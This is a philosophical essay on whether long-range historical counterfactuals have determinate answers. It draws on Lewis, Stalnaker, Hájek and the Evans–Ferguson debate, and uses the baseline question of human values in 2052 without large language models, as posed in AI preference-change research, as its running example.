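# Contingency, chaos and whether long-range historical counterfactuals have determinate answers

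## What does it mean to ask what people would value after decades without AI?

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened (the consequent) if something in the past had been different (the antecedent). The philosopher Daniel Nolan gives an easy case in *The Possibilities of History*: Abraham Lincoln would have been president in June 1865 if John Wilkes Booth had failed to kill him that April. Historians rely on such claims whenever they say that one event caused another. Few people find them mysterious over two months, but over several decades it is much less clear that any definite fact makes them true or false.

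The problem now has a practical use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. In an early call for research, *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued that aiming AI at satisfying human preferences is futile unless one acknowledges that AI can change them. Their main example was the recommender system, the software that picks the next song or video. It learns a user's tastes from past behaviour, its picks alter what the user does next, and what people do shapes what they come to like. They called for a new discipline, "Preference Science", to work out how such changes happen and distinguish permissible change from manipulation.

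People's values also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that views on gender and sexuality have shifted a long way within decades as culture, institutions and material conditions changed. He uses the term "performative target shift" for changes that an AI system causes in the values by which people will later judge it. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute both kinds of change to AI, so it seems necessary to compare against the values people would have come to hold anyway. Recent formal proposals include a baseline of this kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare the preferences expected under an AI system with those expected under a baseline, but leave the choice of baseline open. The older *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender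 Systems* (2022) used the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

Experiments can measure AI's effect on people's views over short periods. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and a study in which short AI dialogues weakened conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. The control group in a randomised trial shows roughly what the other participants would have thought without the AI, but no control group exists for a whole country over thirty years.

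### Fixing the antecedent

Suppose nobody had released a large language model to the public from late 2022 on. What share of a country's adults would, in 2052, name obedience as an important quality to teach children? This "no-AI question" is the example used throughout. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Pollsters have long asked about obedience. The World Values Survey, a long-running series of national polls, has people choose from a list of qualities that children can learn at home. The obedience item yields a simple percentage and concerns something parents argue about.

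"No AI" here means that the later chatbots are never released, while recommender systems and the weaker language models that were already public remain. The answer also depends on why the releases don't happen. If a worldwide religious revival had stopped them, far more people in 2052 might name obedience, but that would be because of the revival, so the comparison wouldn't show the effect of chatbots. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, makes the same point with a barometer. A storm would have followed a drop in the reading if the air pressure had dropped, but not if somebody had pushed the needle with a finger. His remedy, taken from the philosopher James Woodward, is to stipulate an intervention, a change that alters the antecedent and has no independent effect on anything else that matters to the outcome. For example, to ask what would have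 followed if the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not made the 1919 observation of bending starlight that made Einstein famous, it is enough to suppose that clouds hid the stars.

Some theorists of history accept only antecedents that could plausibly have come about, so they would ask what chain of events could have kept every laboratory from releasing a model. Virmajoki replies that looking for the most likely route to the antecedent changes the question, because one ends up studying the effects of the route. The reply seems right for the no-AI question, though stipulating the antecedent is more awkward there than in Eddington's case. Eddington's case requires a cloud to pass once, while the no-AI case requires that no model be released for thirty years, on any occasion when some company would otherwise have gone ahead, and that the public draw no lesson from this. Even if such a history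 is unlikely, the stipulation only has to make clear what differs at the start, so that we can study what would have followed, which Virmajoki considers the harder and more interesting part.

### Horizon and grain

The branch point is the moment when the imagined history diverges from the actual one, here the end of November 2022. The horizon is the time between the branch point and the date in question, here about thirty years. The no-AI question would be nearly trivial if it were about Christmas 2022, because a few weeks without chatbots could hardly have changed how a nation thinks about raising children. By 2052, many of the adults alive at the branch point have died, the rest are thirty years older, and almost everyone under twenty-nine in the sample was conceived as a result of events after the branch point.

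Grain is the level of detail one wants. The no-AI question as worded is about an exact share, but somebody might want to know only the share to within ten points, which side has the majority, or whether obedience gained or lost ground after 2022. The choice matters because many complete histories contain no release of a language model and otherwise fit the antecedent equally well. These are the candidate worlds, and the cross-world spread is how much they differ on a given outcome, at a given horizon and grain.

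Suppose there are two invented countries, each with three candidate worlds. In country A, 38 per cent named obedience in 2022, and the share in 2052 is 24, 29 or 33 per cent, depending on the candidate world. In country B, the share was 50 per cent in 2022 and is 46, 52 or 55 per cent in 2052.

| Grain | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share | The worlds disagree | The worlds disagree |
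| Share within ten points | Within ten points of 30 in every world | Within ten points of 50 in every world |
| Which side has the majority | Most adults leave obedience out in every world | The worlds disagree |
| Direction of the trend since 2022 | Down in every world | The worlds disagree |

In both countries, the share varies by nine points across the candidate worlds. Every question coarser than the exact share has a single answer in A, but in B even the question about the majority does not, because the share is above half in some candidate worlds and below half in others. Making a question coarser usually improves the chance that it has a single answer, but how much depends on where the shares fall relative to the question's threshold.

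### Three ways for an answer to be missing

People who say that "nobody can know" what would have happened may have any of three troubles in mind.

One reason we may be unable to answer a question is ordinary ignorance. Suppose a polling firm collected a thousand questionnaires in October 2022 and a fire destroyed them before anyone had counted them. The marks on the paper had already settled what share the count would have shown for each response, so there is an answer, but it is lost.

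A counterfactual can also lack a determinate answer because its antecedent is vague. Virmajoki's example is again Eddington, a Quaker whose religion gave him a particular wish to reconcile British and German science after the First World War. Whether he would have observed the bending of starlight had he not been a Quaker depends on whether one imagines him with another religious belief or with no faith in humanity left, and these lead to very different outcomes. "A world without AI" is vague in the same way until someone rewords the question to specify which systems are missing, from when, and by what means.

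Even with a precise antecedent and unlimited knowledge, the outcome may differ among the candidate worlds. The counterfactual question is then indeterminate, meaning that it has no single true answer, not even one that nobody can find. Nolan thinks there is no such answer to who would have been president in 1990 had Lincoln lived. The debate over whether long-range counterfactuals have determinate answers is about such differences among candidate worlds, and it requires a theory of what makes a counterfactual true.

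The border between vagueness and disagreement is not perfectly sharp. In principle, one could refine the antecedent down to the position of every molecule on 30 November 2022, until only one candidate was left (in a world without chance). But that would be a different question, which nobody has a reason to ask. Someone who wonders how AI has affected attitudes towards obedience does not have a particular arrangement of molecules in mind.

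### Contingency and the replayed tape

How much the candidate worlds disagree depends on how contingent the outcome is. In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Virmajoki reads her account as also including sensitivity to factors that intervene along the way. This definition is more useful than the everyday sense of "contingent", which is often accidental or uncaused, and it separates contingency from chance. Eddington's observation, for example, had causes but was still highly contingent, since bad weather on one day would have prevented it.

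How contingent an outcome is also depends on how it is described. Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that counterfactuals are sensitive to the description they use but still make objective claims that evidence can support or undermine. An exact share for 2052 may depend on many accidents, while a downward trend in the same country depends on very few. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *How fragile was history?*, finds similar differences between fields. Somebody else would have arrived at relativity without Einstein, perhaps a little later, but only Dostoyevsky would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. Lewis suggests that ideas such as liberalism and democracy may fall somewhere in between.

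The best-known picture of contingency comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He expected evolution to take a radically different course. The philosopher John Beatty points out in the essay *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould described two different experiments. In some passages the tape runs again from an identical starting point, and in others some early event is changed very slightly. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a replay from an identical start must give the same result, so only an altered start can lead to a different one. If there is real chance in the world, the replay can diverge without any alteration. Beatty prefers the identical start because the altered one doesn't explain where the small differences come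 from.

Asking what people would value after decades without AI means supposing a large change to history, because AI releases stop. After that, histories can diverge through chance or through initial differences too small for anyone to specify in the antecedent. Either will produce candidate worlds in which people value different things, so we can ask whether the question has a determinate answer before physicists settle whether chance is real.

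Beatty's earlier article *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) draws a related distinction between two senses of contingency. In the first, the same start may lead to different ends. For example, two small simulated populations of a hundred, with the same initial gene frequencies and no natural selection, drift apart. In the second, the outcome depends on where things began. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is not contingent in this sense, because it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its past can't be inferred from its position. It is an empirical question whether schooling and prosperity pull every country towards the same low regard for obedience. If they do, attitudes to obedience are like the marble, and thirty years of accidents will have little effect on them.

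Biology has produced some approximations to a replay, with mixed results. Beatty's article describes the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged type that creeps along twigs and a long-legged type that runs on trunks and on the ground. Whether the outcomes recur therefore depends on whether we compare species or types.

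The later essay discusses an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, whose group has kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions. Their food included citrate, which the bacteria could not use. After 30,000 generations none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it, and by 31,500 generations exactly one had. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and rerun its evolution, and the ability then arose repeatedly. The outcome was very contingent from the first generation but much less contingent from a later branch point, so how contingent an outcome is depends on the branch point as well as on the grain.

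### One air molecule

Suppose now that the language models arrived on schedule and the only difference from actual history was the position of a single air molecule in November 2022. Would the same share of adults name obedience in 2052?

There is very probably no exact figure for the share of people who would hold a given value after decades without AI. A tiny disturbance in the air can grow until the weather differs, and different weather changes when people leave the house, whom they meet and when they go to bed. Lewis points out that about a hundred million genetically distinct sperm compete for one egg, so a delay of a minute is enough for a different child to be conceived. That child then disturbs the timing of other people's lives, and after thirty years there would be different voters, different teachers and perhaps different leaders. Yet nobody would say that the original disturbance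 had influenced the nation's values, since an equally small one in the opposite direction might have raised the share instead of lowering it.

The difference between any two histories therefore has two components. The systematic effect is the part that the supposed change tends to produce in most candidate worlds, as chatbots might if they made parents somewhat less inclined to demand obedience. Incidental divergence is the part that any tiny, irrelevant change would also have produced by disturbing later accidents. Averages give one simple way to separate them. Let *a* be the actual share in 2052 and *w* the share in one particular no-AI world. Let *m*₁ be the average over worlds that keep the language models and differ from ours at the branch point only by a stray molecule, and *m*₀ the average over the no-AI candidate worlds. Then

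*a* − *w* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*a* − *m*₁) − (*w* − *m*₀).

The first bracket is the systematic effect. The other two are incidental divergence. One is how far the actual world lies from the average world with AI, and the other is how far the chosen no-AI world lies from the average no-AI world. Kanwal and Tran compare expected preferences, which are also averages, so their measure excludes incidental divergence.

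If, to use invented numbers, the share of people who value obedience is 30 per cent in the actual world and 36 per cent in the chosen no-AI world, AI appears to have lowered it by six points. But if worlds with language models average 33 per cent and worlds without them average 29, the systematic effect of AI is to raise the share by four points, and accidents have reversed the sign in this comparison. Even complete knowledge of one no-AI history through 2052 would therefore not show what AI had done to people's values.

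## Can a question about what would have happened have no true answer?

Philosophers mostly explain what makes a counterfactual true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the world most similar to ours among those where A happens. David Lewis, who published a rival account in 1973, doubted that there is always one such world. For example, if the French composer Georges Bizet and the Italian composer Giuseppe Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither change seems smaller. Lewis therefore allowed ties, and counted a counterfactual as true only if C holds in all the most similar worlds where A happens.

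Nolan's condition explains the verdict on Lincoln. He assumes that the United States would still have existed in 1990 if Booth had failed. But the 125 years in between could have gone in many ways, and equally good candidates for what would have happened end with different presidents. So there is no particular person who would have been president. Some claims about such cases are still true, because they hold in all the candidate histories. Nolan's example is a hypothetical successful North Korean nuclear strike on South Korea in 2013. No particular history is the one that would have followed, but in every feasible one other countries condemn the strike and South Korea responds with force.

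### Which worlds are the most similar?

Kit Fine showed in 1975 that overall resemblance, the obvious measure of similarity, gives the wrong results. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the mechanism fails is far more like ours than one in which cities burn, so overall resemblance implies that there would have been no holocaust.

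The no-AI question would have the same problem. A world without language models whose share in 2052 happened to match the actual share would count as more similar to ours than a world where the share had diverged. AI would then appear to have changed almost nothing, but only because of how we chose the comparison.

David Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters in judging how similar a possible world is to ours. Avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law matters most, followed by maximizing the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world, and then avoiding even small violations of law. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the relevant no-AI worlds match ours until about November 2022, diverge through some small change, and follow the laws of nature from then on.

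Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a long unpublished draft, that giving even "little" weight to later resemblance is too much. Suppose a machine will destroy the world if a certain chancy coin lands tails, and nobody ever tosses the coin. A world where it lands heads is much more like ours than one where it lands tails. If later resemblance has any weight at all, then the coin would have landed heads if tossed, which is absurd. Something similar could happen in the invented country B, where the lowest share in any no-AI world is 46 per cent. If the actual share turned out to be 45 per cent, the slightest weight on later resemblance would favour the 46 per cent world, and we would conclude that there would have been no majority for obedience.

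In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek also attacks the priority that David Lewis's ranking gives to exact match. Hájek did not click his fingers last year, and he asks when he would have clicked them if he had done so at some time that year. The later the click, the longer the imagined year matches the actual one, so on Lewis's ranking he would have clicked at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. Likewise, if a radioactive atom that did not decay last year had decayed, it would have done so in the final second, although that is the least probable second of the year. The same problem arises for the question of what would have followed if governments had banned language models "at some point in the 2030s", because the ban would have to come at the very end of 2039. The no-AI question avoids this problem because it gives a date.

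Hájek thinks that such cases are symptoms of a deeper mistake. He regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction made under a supposition: we go back to some moment, change something, and say how things develop from there. Nobody thinks that a prediction about next year is true because next year will resemble something as closely as possible, so he sees no reason why resemblance should matter for counterfactuals. He thinks the chance that the outcome had is what matters. This removes the ranking of worlds but leaves the set of histories that had some chance of following from the branch point, and we can still ask whether they all have the same outcome.

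### Either it would have or it would not have

In every candidate world where the survey is still running in 2052, the pollsters would have got some figure. It doesn't follow that there is a particular figure they would have got. Similarly, if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have shared a nationality, but there is no particular nationality they would have shared.

The protest often draws on conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. Stalnaker kept this principle. On his theory, a counterfactual is evaluated at a single world, where C either happens or doesn't. For cases where several worlds tie, he proposed in 1981 that a counterfactual is true if it is true whichever world we choose, false if it is false whichever we choose, and otherwise neither. "They would both have been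 French" is then neither true nor false. The whole either-or sentence is still true, because one half of it is true whichever world we choose.

David Lewis rejected the principle. Both halves are false on his theory because neither holds in all the tied worlds. Stefánsson (2017) notes in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that Lewis admitted this sounds like a contradiction.

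The table applies both theories to the invented countries. A's share was 38 per cent in 2022 and 24, 29 and 33 per cent in the no-AI worlds. B's share was 50 per cent in 2022 and 46, 52 and 55 per cent in the no-AI worlds.

| Claim about 2052 without language models | David Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| A: exactly 29 per cent would have named obedience | False | Neither true nor false |
| A: most adults would have left obedience out | True | True |
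| A: the share would have fallen since 2022 | True | True |
| B: exactly 52 per cent would have named obedience | False | Neither true nor false |
| B: exactly 57 per cent would have named obedience | False | False |
| B: the share would have been within ten points of 50 | True | True |
| B: a majority would have named obedience | False | Neither true nor false |
| B: the share would have risen since 2022 | False | Neither true nor false |

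The two theories count the same claims as true, and both rule out 57 per cent for country B because no candidate world has that figure. They differ on claims that are true in some candidate worlds and false in others.

That difference affects how confident one may be. A majority names obedience in two of country B's three candidate worlds. If these worlds are equally probable, it seems reasonable to be two-thirds confident that a majority would have named obedience and one-third confident that it would not. Stefánsson takes such judgements as support for conditional excluded middle. But anyone who accepts David Lewis's theory, and knows that the outcome differs between the worlds, knows that both claims are false and should have no confidence in either. They have to make the probability part of the claim and say that there would have been a two-thirds probability of a majority naming obedience.

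Stalnaker told a story that shows why a question about what would have happened might have no true answer. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they see how it landed. One says heads and the other says tails, and one of them is right, just as someone may correctly guess what was in the questionnaires that burned in October 2022. Now suppose the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right unless some further fact settles the matter. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong. He argues that if something had already fixed how the coin would land, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

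### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek thinks that most counterfactuals people have ever uttered are false, even the claim that a cup would have fallen if somebody had let go of it. If he is right, long-range counterfactuals are no different from most everyday ones in being false, and we need some other way to say what is wrong with them.

His argument relies on a conflict between "would" and "might not". It sounds contradictory to say that this coin would land heads if I tossed it, but that it might land tails. On David Lewis's theory it is a contradiction, because "might not" is the negation of "would". Stalnaker and Keith DeRose reply that "might" expresses the speaker's ignorance, so both claims could be true, though nobody could properly assert them together. Stefánsson finds this inadequate because quantum mechanics, on a common interpretation, gives a dropped plate a tiny chance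 of flying off sideways, and that possibility is physical and doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

Stefánsson replies that facts about what would have happened, or "counterfacts", are a basic part of reality and are not settled by ordinary facts about the actual world. "The plate might not have fallen" then means only that the ordinary facts don't determine that it would have fallen. It may still be true that it would have. He makes a comparison with the future, saying that his plate might fly off sideways at lunch today but very probably won't.

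If there are counterfacts, the no-AI question could have an exact answer, say 52.3 per cent, that no evidence could ever reveal, and what looks like indeterminacy would be ignorance. Hájek objects that these facts rest on nothing. There would have to be one for every possible supposition, and presumably more for suppositions in which those facts were different. Stefánsson accepts some strange consequences, including a fact about exactly how his partner would have dropped a plate she never dropped, because counterfacts let everyday counterfactuals be true. That motive is reasonable for claims about the plate but much weaker for a percentage in 2052, since nobody firmly believes in a particular figure that a theory would need to preserve.

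The argument also needs the claim that there is nearly always a "might not". Hájek's most general reason for this is chance. A gust of wind or a quick hand occasionally stops a falling cup from hitting the floor, and quantum mechanics adds stranger possibilities. He argues that even a very high chance of an outcome does not make it true that the outcome would happen. He imagines 100 million tosses of a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads each time. If a high chance were enough, the first toss would land heads, so would the second, and so on, so all of them would. But the chance of all heads is only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule they would not all land heads, which is a contradiction. The only other step in the reasoning is that if B would have happened and C would have happened, then both would have. Hájek thinks that step is much safer than the rule that a high chance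 is enough.

The same arithmetic makes long horizons harder than short ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that each week has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing without an upheaval that changes how a nation brings up its children, and that the weeks are independent. The chance of getting through thirty years, or roughly 1,565 weeks, without such an upheaval is about 21 per cent, so assuming that none will happen is almost safe for any one week but probably wrong for the whole period.

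One popular reply to the argument from chance appeals to context. Karen Lewis, a philosopher of language, holds that a possible world counts against a counterfactual only if it is relevant to the conversation. The survey article *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?* uses the example of Sophie, who missed a parade where Pedro Martinez danced on a float. "If Sophie had gone, she would have seen Pedro" sounds true until somebody mentions that she might have got stuck behind a tall person. On Karen Lewis's view, the sentence was true before that remark changed the context.

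Hájek answers by comparing the remark about Sophie with a host's remark that all the beer is in the fridge, meaning the beer bought that afternoon. If the talk later turns to all the beer in the world, the host can still maintain that the earlier remark was true. But somebody reminded of the tall spectator takes back the remark about Sophie instead of defending it in that way. Hájek argues that the chance of a blocked view was there whether or not anybody had mentioned it.

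Even in a world without chance, the consequent of many counterfactuals might not follow, because their antecedents are unspecific. Hájek imagines a thin glass that breaks wherever it is struck, except on a tough spot on its base. It is false that the glass would break if struck, because it might be struck on that spot. Similarly, it is false that if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy. One way of making the antecedent true can be enough to make the claim false, and a world could lack language models in countless ways.

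Sandgren and Steele (2020) reply in *Levelling counterfactual scepticism* that counterfactuals contain a tacit clause much like "other things being equal". "If Alice had come, the party would have been fun" means that it would have been fun in fitting circumstances, and the subject under discussion determines which circumstances fit. The subject here is Alice's effect on company, so a possible house fire doesn't count against the claim. The clause doesn't make "The coin would have landed heads" true, because chance is part of how ordinary coin tosses work rather than an outside interference.

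The survey raises a difficulty for this reply. Suppose that, unknown to the speakers, Sophie went to the parade and got stuck behind someone tall. When they find out, they will say the claim about her was wrong. But if the claim included the tacit clause, it should still have been right, because the circumstances were not fitting.

The clause has a further problem over a span of thirty years. A study of how a nation's values change would most obviously exclude wars, epidemics and religious revivals as interferences. But these are among the things that change values, so they are part of the subject, just as landing tails is part of coin tossing. A history without any of them would also be unusual. Hájek makes the general point against theories that keep atypical events out of the most similar worlds, arguing that it would be very atypical if nothing atypical ever happened.

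Even the coarse claims in the table may be false by Hájek's strict standard. There were only three no-AI worlds for country A, and obedience became less popular in all of them. A full set would include every history with any chance of following, and in some of these a revival makes obedience popular again, so by his standard it is false that the share would have fallen. Nolan avoids this result by considering only feasible histories. Hájek himself allows that a counterfactual is approximately true when the chance of its consequent was close to 1, and thinks approximate truth is usually all we need in conversation.

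Judged by approximate truth, claims about cups again differ from claims about distant presidents. The cup would almost certainly have fallen, and it may be that the share in a country like A would almost certainly have gone down. No exact percentage for 2052 is anywhere near that certain. Of the positions considered so far, only Stefánsson's allows such a figure to be true.

### Falling back on probabilities

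Hájek exempts from his scepticism those counterfactuals that state a probability themselves. On his account, "if A had been the case, it is *p* probable that C would have been" is true when

ch*ₜ*(C | A) = *p*.

Here ch*ₜ* is objective chance at a "fork time" *t*, shortly but not too shortly before the time of A. The left-hand side is the chance of C, given A, at that time. A plain "would" is the special case where *p* is 1. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb requires only a very high chance, but Hájek points out that the difference can matter. If a patient dies after taking a pill, the family has a weaker case against a doctor who said the patient would very probably survive it than against one who said the patient would survive it.

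This seems to give the right kind of answer to the no-AI question. We would say that there would have been, say, a 70 per cent chance of a majority in country B naming obedience, rather than that a majority would have named it. But a list of candidate worlds isn't enough to make such a statement true. If a majority names obedience in two of three worlds, the probability is two-thirds only if the three worlds are equally probable, and nothing in the list makes them so.

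A statement of the chance must also give a date, because the chance can change over time. In November 2022, the chance of a majority in 2052 without language models may have been 70 per cent. By 2050, opinion may have shifted enough to make it 95 per cent in one candidate world and 5 per cent in another. "There would have been a 70 per cent chance" can therefore be true of November 2022, the time of the fork. If it is meant about 2050, it has the same defect as a statement of the exact share, because the chance differs between candidate worlds.

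Hájek's formula creates another difficulty when the antecedent is improbable and lasts for decades. He places the fork a little before the antecedent so that Nixon can approach the button smoothly instead of lunging at it. But most histories in which no company releases a language model for thirty years may include a war, a worldwide ban or an economic collapse. The chance of a majority, given that no model appears, then includes the effects of whatever prevented the models' release. The remedy, as with Virmajoki's barometer, is to stipulate an intervention, which may give a very different chance of a majority.

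Whether any such number exists depends on what chance is. If chances are frequencies, we need a class of similar cases, and no group of countries has gone through these thirty years without language models. Other theories derive chances from the simplest and most informative account of the world's regularities, or treat chances as tendencies in things. Hájek doesn't choose between these theories, but replies that chance is still much better established than similarity, because the sciences already rely on it and it has a well-developed mathematics.

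One event may have several chances at once. According to the survey, Nina Emery argues that any plausible way of keeping ordinary counterfactuals true, or at least fit to assert, implies this. For example, given the position of every molecule and deterministic laws, the chance of a majority for obedience is 0 or 1. Given only the facts about a country's schooling, religion and age structure, it might be 70 per cent. The sentence about a 70 per cent chance is then true at one level of description and false at another, so anyone using it has to say which facts the chance is based on.

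Kocurek's *Does Chance Undermine Would?* raises a different objection, based on two of the sceptical argument's own principles. The first is that if something would happen, it is false that it might not happen. The second is that whatever would have had some chance of happening might have happened. If a coin were going to land heads despite having some chance of not doing so, it would land heads. But it would also have a chance of not landing heads, so by the second principle it might not, which contradicts the first. The principles therefore imply that such a case is impossible, and that anything that will happen has no chance of failing to happen.

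If we accept this odd result, "the coin might land heads" implies that there might be no chance of tails, which contradicts "there would be some chance of tails". A tossed coin could then never have had both a chance of heads and a chance of tails, and it could never be right to say "a 70 per cent chance". Hájek needs such statements about chance to be true, because he uses them to explain why false counterfactuals are still useful.

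Kocurek avoids the sceptic's conclusion by distinguishing truth from settled truth, which requires a chance of 1. The sceptic's principles then show only that most counterfactuals are unsettled. Most claims about the future are unsettled too, and we don't call them false for that reason. Hájek replies that events eventually settle claims about the future. In 2052 pollsters can ask actual adults about obedience, but nobody will ever collect the answers of adults in a world without language models. Kocurek acknowledges this difference but doubts that it is enough to make a counterfactual false.

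For someone who has to act on an estimate, these disputes matter less than they seem to. Stefánsson adopts a version of a rule named after the philosopher Brian Skyrms, under which one's confidence that B would have happened if A had happened should equal the chance one expects B to have had, given A. Someone who thinks the chance of a majority was equally likely to be 60 or 80 per cent should therefore be 70 per cent confident. Hájek would not be 70 per cent confident that a majority would have named obedience, because he thinks that claim false, but he could use the same evidence to estimate the chance and would arrive at the same number.

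### Morgenbesser's coin

Hájek's formula and David Lewis's ranking both allow everything after the branch point to turn out differently, but in practice people often assume that some later events would have happened anyway. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser drew attention to this habit, and Phillips (2007) describes it in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*. In one case, a man tosses an indeterministic coin and calls heads while it is in the air. It lands tails, and he seems right to say he would have won if he had bet tails, even though the chance of tails was only a half when he made the call. In another, a man narrowly misses a plane, which then crashes because of unexpected chance events. He is relieved because he would probably be dead if he had caught it.

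In both cases people assume that the later chance event would have turned out as it did, because the change they imagine does not affect it. Gundersen and Kallestrup spell out the reasoning, which is that supposing the antecedent true does not change a fact that has nothing to do with it. This habit would make many counterfactuals more determinate, because the candidate worlds agree on every later event that we may hold fixed, and we can leave those events out when comparing the actual history with the imagined one.

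Goodsell (2022), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that it is a mistake to infer "the coin would have fallen the same way whatever the bet" from "the bet does not cause the coin to fall as it does". Noordhof, in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, accepts a restricted version of this inference. He requires the event's probability to be independent of the antecedent, not just a lack of actual causal influence. His example is Fred, who takes his hat on a rainy day without noticing the rain. The rain did not cause him to take it, but if it had been dry he might have noticed and left the hat at home, so we can't assume that he would still have taken it.

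However, a test based only on probability would hold too many actual events fixed. Releasing a chatbot in 2022 presumably does not change the probability of rain in Paris on a given day in 2040, but it may still change whether it rains, because tiny disturbances in the air grow. If we kept the actual rain, we would have to suppose that a different sequence of weather produced the same shower by coincidence. The natural requirement is therefore that the antecedent neither influences the event nor changes its probability.

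Soon after the branch point, a great deal passes this test. On 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Argentina beat France on penalties in the World Cup final. Most people would readily say that Argentina would have won without ChatGPT. Even here the test is harder to pass than it looks, since some people in the stadium had probably tried the chatbot. *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* discusses an argument that the most similar worlds differ from ours everywhere that light from the changed event could reach. If so, nothing on Earth would pass the test after a tenth of a second. The essay rejects this argument, partly because the argument applies David Lewis's 1979 ranking to a world with chance, which the ranking did not cover.

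The milder requirement of actual influence excludes things more slowly, but over thirty years it excludes most of what matters to the no-AI question. Like the stray air molecule, an evening spent with a chatbot soon alters the weather and who is conceived. We can't hold fixed the winner of an election in 2044 if some of the voters would never have been born. What we can still hold fixed is mostly events that people and weather don't affect, such as a solar flare or the path of an asteroid. If a solar storm blacked out half of Europe in 2040, we should include the same storm in the no-AI worlds, but we couldn't assume that the same ministers would be in charge of restoring the power.

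## Why do historians distrust counterfactuals that run for decades?

Historians have mostly worried about the evidence for counterfactuals, not about what would make them true. The British historian E. H. Carr called counterfactuals "parlour games" in *What Is History?* (1961), and many colleagues agreed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, cites the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who held that historians should ask only what the evidence obliges them to conclude happened.

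That rule is hard to keep. Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) observes in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that this implies socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Historians can't avoid counterfactuals entirely because causal claims rely on them, and most of the recent debate is about which ones they can defend.

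### Ferguson and Evans

Niall Ferguson's collection *Virtual History* (1997) made counterfactuals fashionable among professional historians. It includes chapters on an England without Oliver Cromwell and a Soviet Union that survives because Mikhail Gorbachev never leads it. Ferguson was arguing against determinism, the view that large social and economic forces determine the course of history. In the subtitle of his introduction, he proposed a "chaotic" theory of the past, borrowing the term from the mathematics of systems in which tiny differences grow rapidly.

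Ferguson's own best-known scenario starts in August 1914. He suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war even for a few weeks, Germany might have won on the continent and Europe might have become something like today's European Union, with British overseas power largely intact. Lebow points out that Germany would have had to defeat Russia as well as France, then run the continent in a way that benefited the losers, and the losers would have had to accept it. Germany would also have had to want no further wars or colonies and become more liberal. Lebow complains that Ferguson offers no argument connecting the German victory to this peaceful outcome.

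Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, mainly targets long timelines of this kind in *Altered Pasts* (2013). According to Sunstein, Evans finds them unconvincing because they skip too many links in the causal chain after the altered event. In a 2014 review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, which imagines a world without the First World War, Evans also objected that counterfactual historians are inconsistent. He argued that they use chance to start an alternative history and then become rigid determinists, letting each consequence follow from the last as if nothing could interfere.

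The charge fits Ferguson well, and his appeal to chaos strengthens it. If a slight change in 1914 could have altered Europe's course, equally slight changes in 1915 or 1933 could have altered the course of the Europe he imagines.

The charge is weaker against Lebow. Evans thinks the procedure is arbitrary because Lebow derives many contradictory futures from the archduke's survival. But if the possible worlds in which the archduke survives develop differently, a writer who sets out several incompatible futures describes the situation better than one who picks a favourite.

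Evans makes counterfactual claims too. Sunstein notes that he argues that if Britain had kept out of either world war, Germany would probably have declared war on it anyway. Evans also holds that German democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, though he thinks a military dictatorship with Nazi support could have replaced it instead of a Nazi takeover. On his view, democracy falls in the candidate worlds, but what replaces it varies. In his review of Lebow, he similarly writes that chance determines the fates of individuals but has much less influence on the wider contexts in which they live.

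Nolan wrote *The Possibilities of History* partly as a reply to Evans. He argues that historians need counterfactuals to explain, say, why a world war broke out in 1914 and not during the Agadir crisis of 1911, and to decide who deserves praise or blame. Evans thinks historians first establish causes and only then infer what would have happened without them, whereas Nolan thinks they go back and forth between the two. Yet Nolan agrees that detailed alternative histories running for decades or centuries are "marginal" to good historical work. They can make people less likely to see whatever happened as inevitable, but he thinks short-run counterfactuals may do that equally well. He also doubts that any particular person would have been president in 1990 had Lincoln lived, which is another reason for caution.

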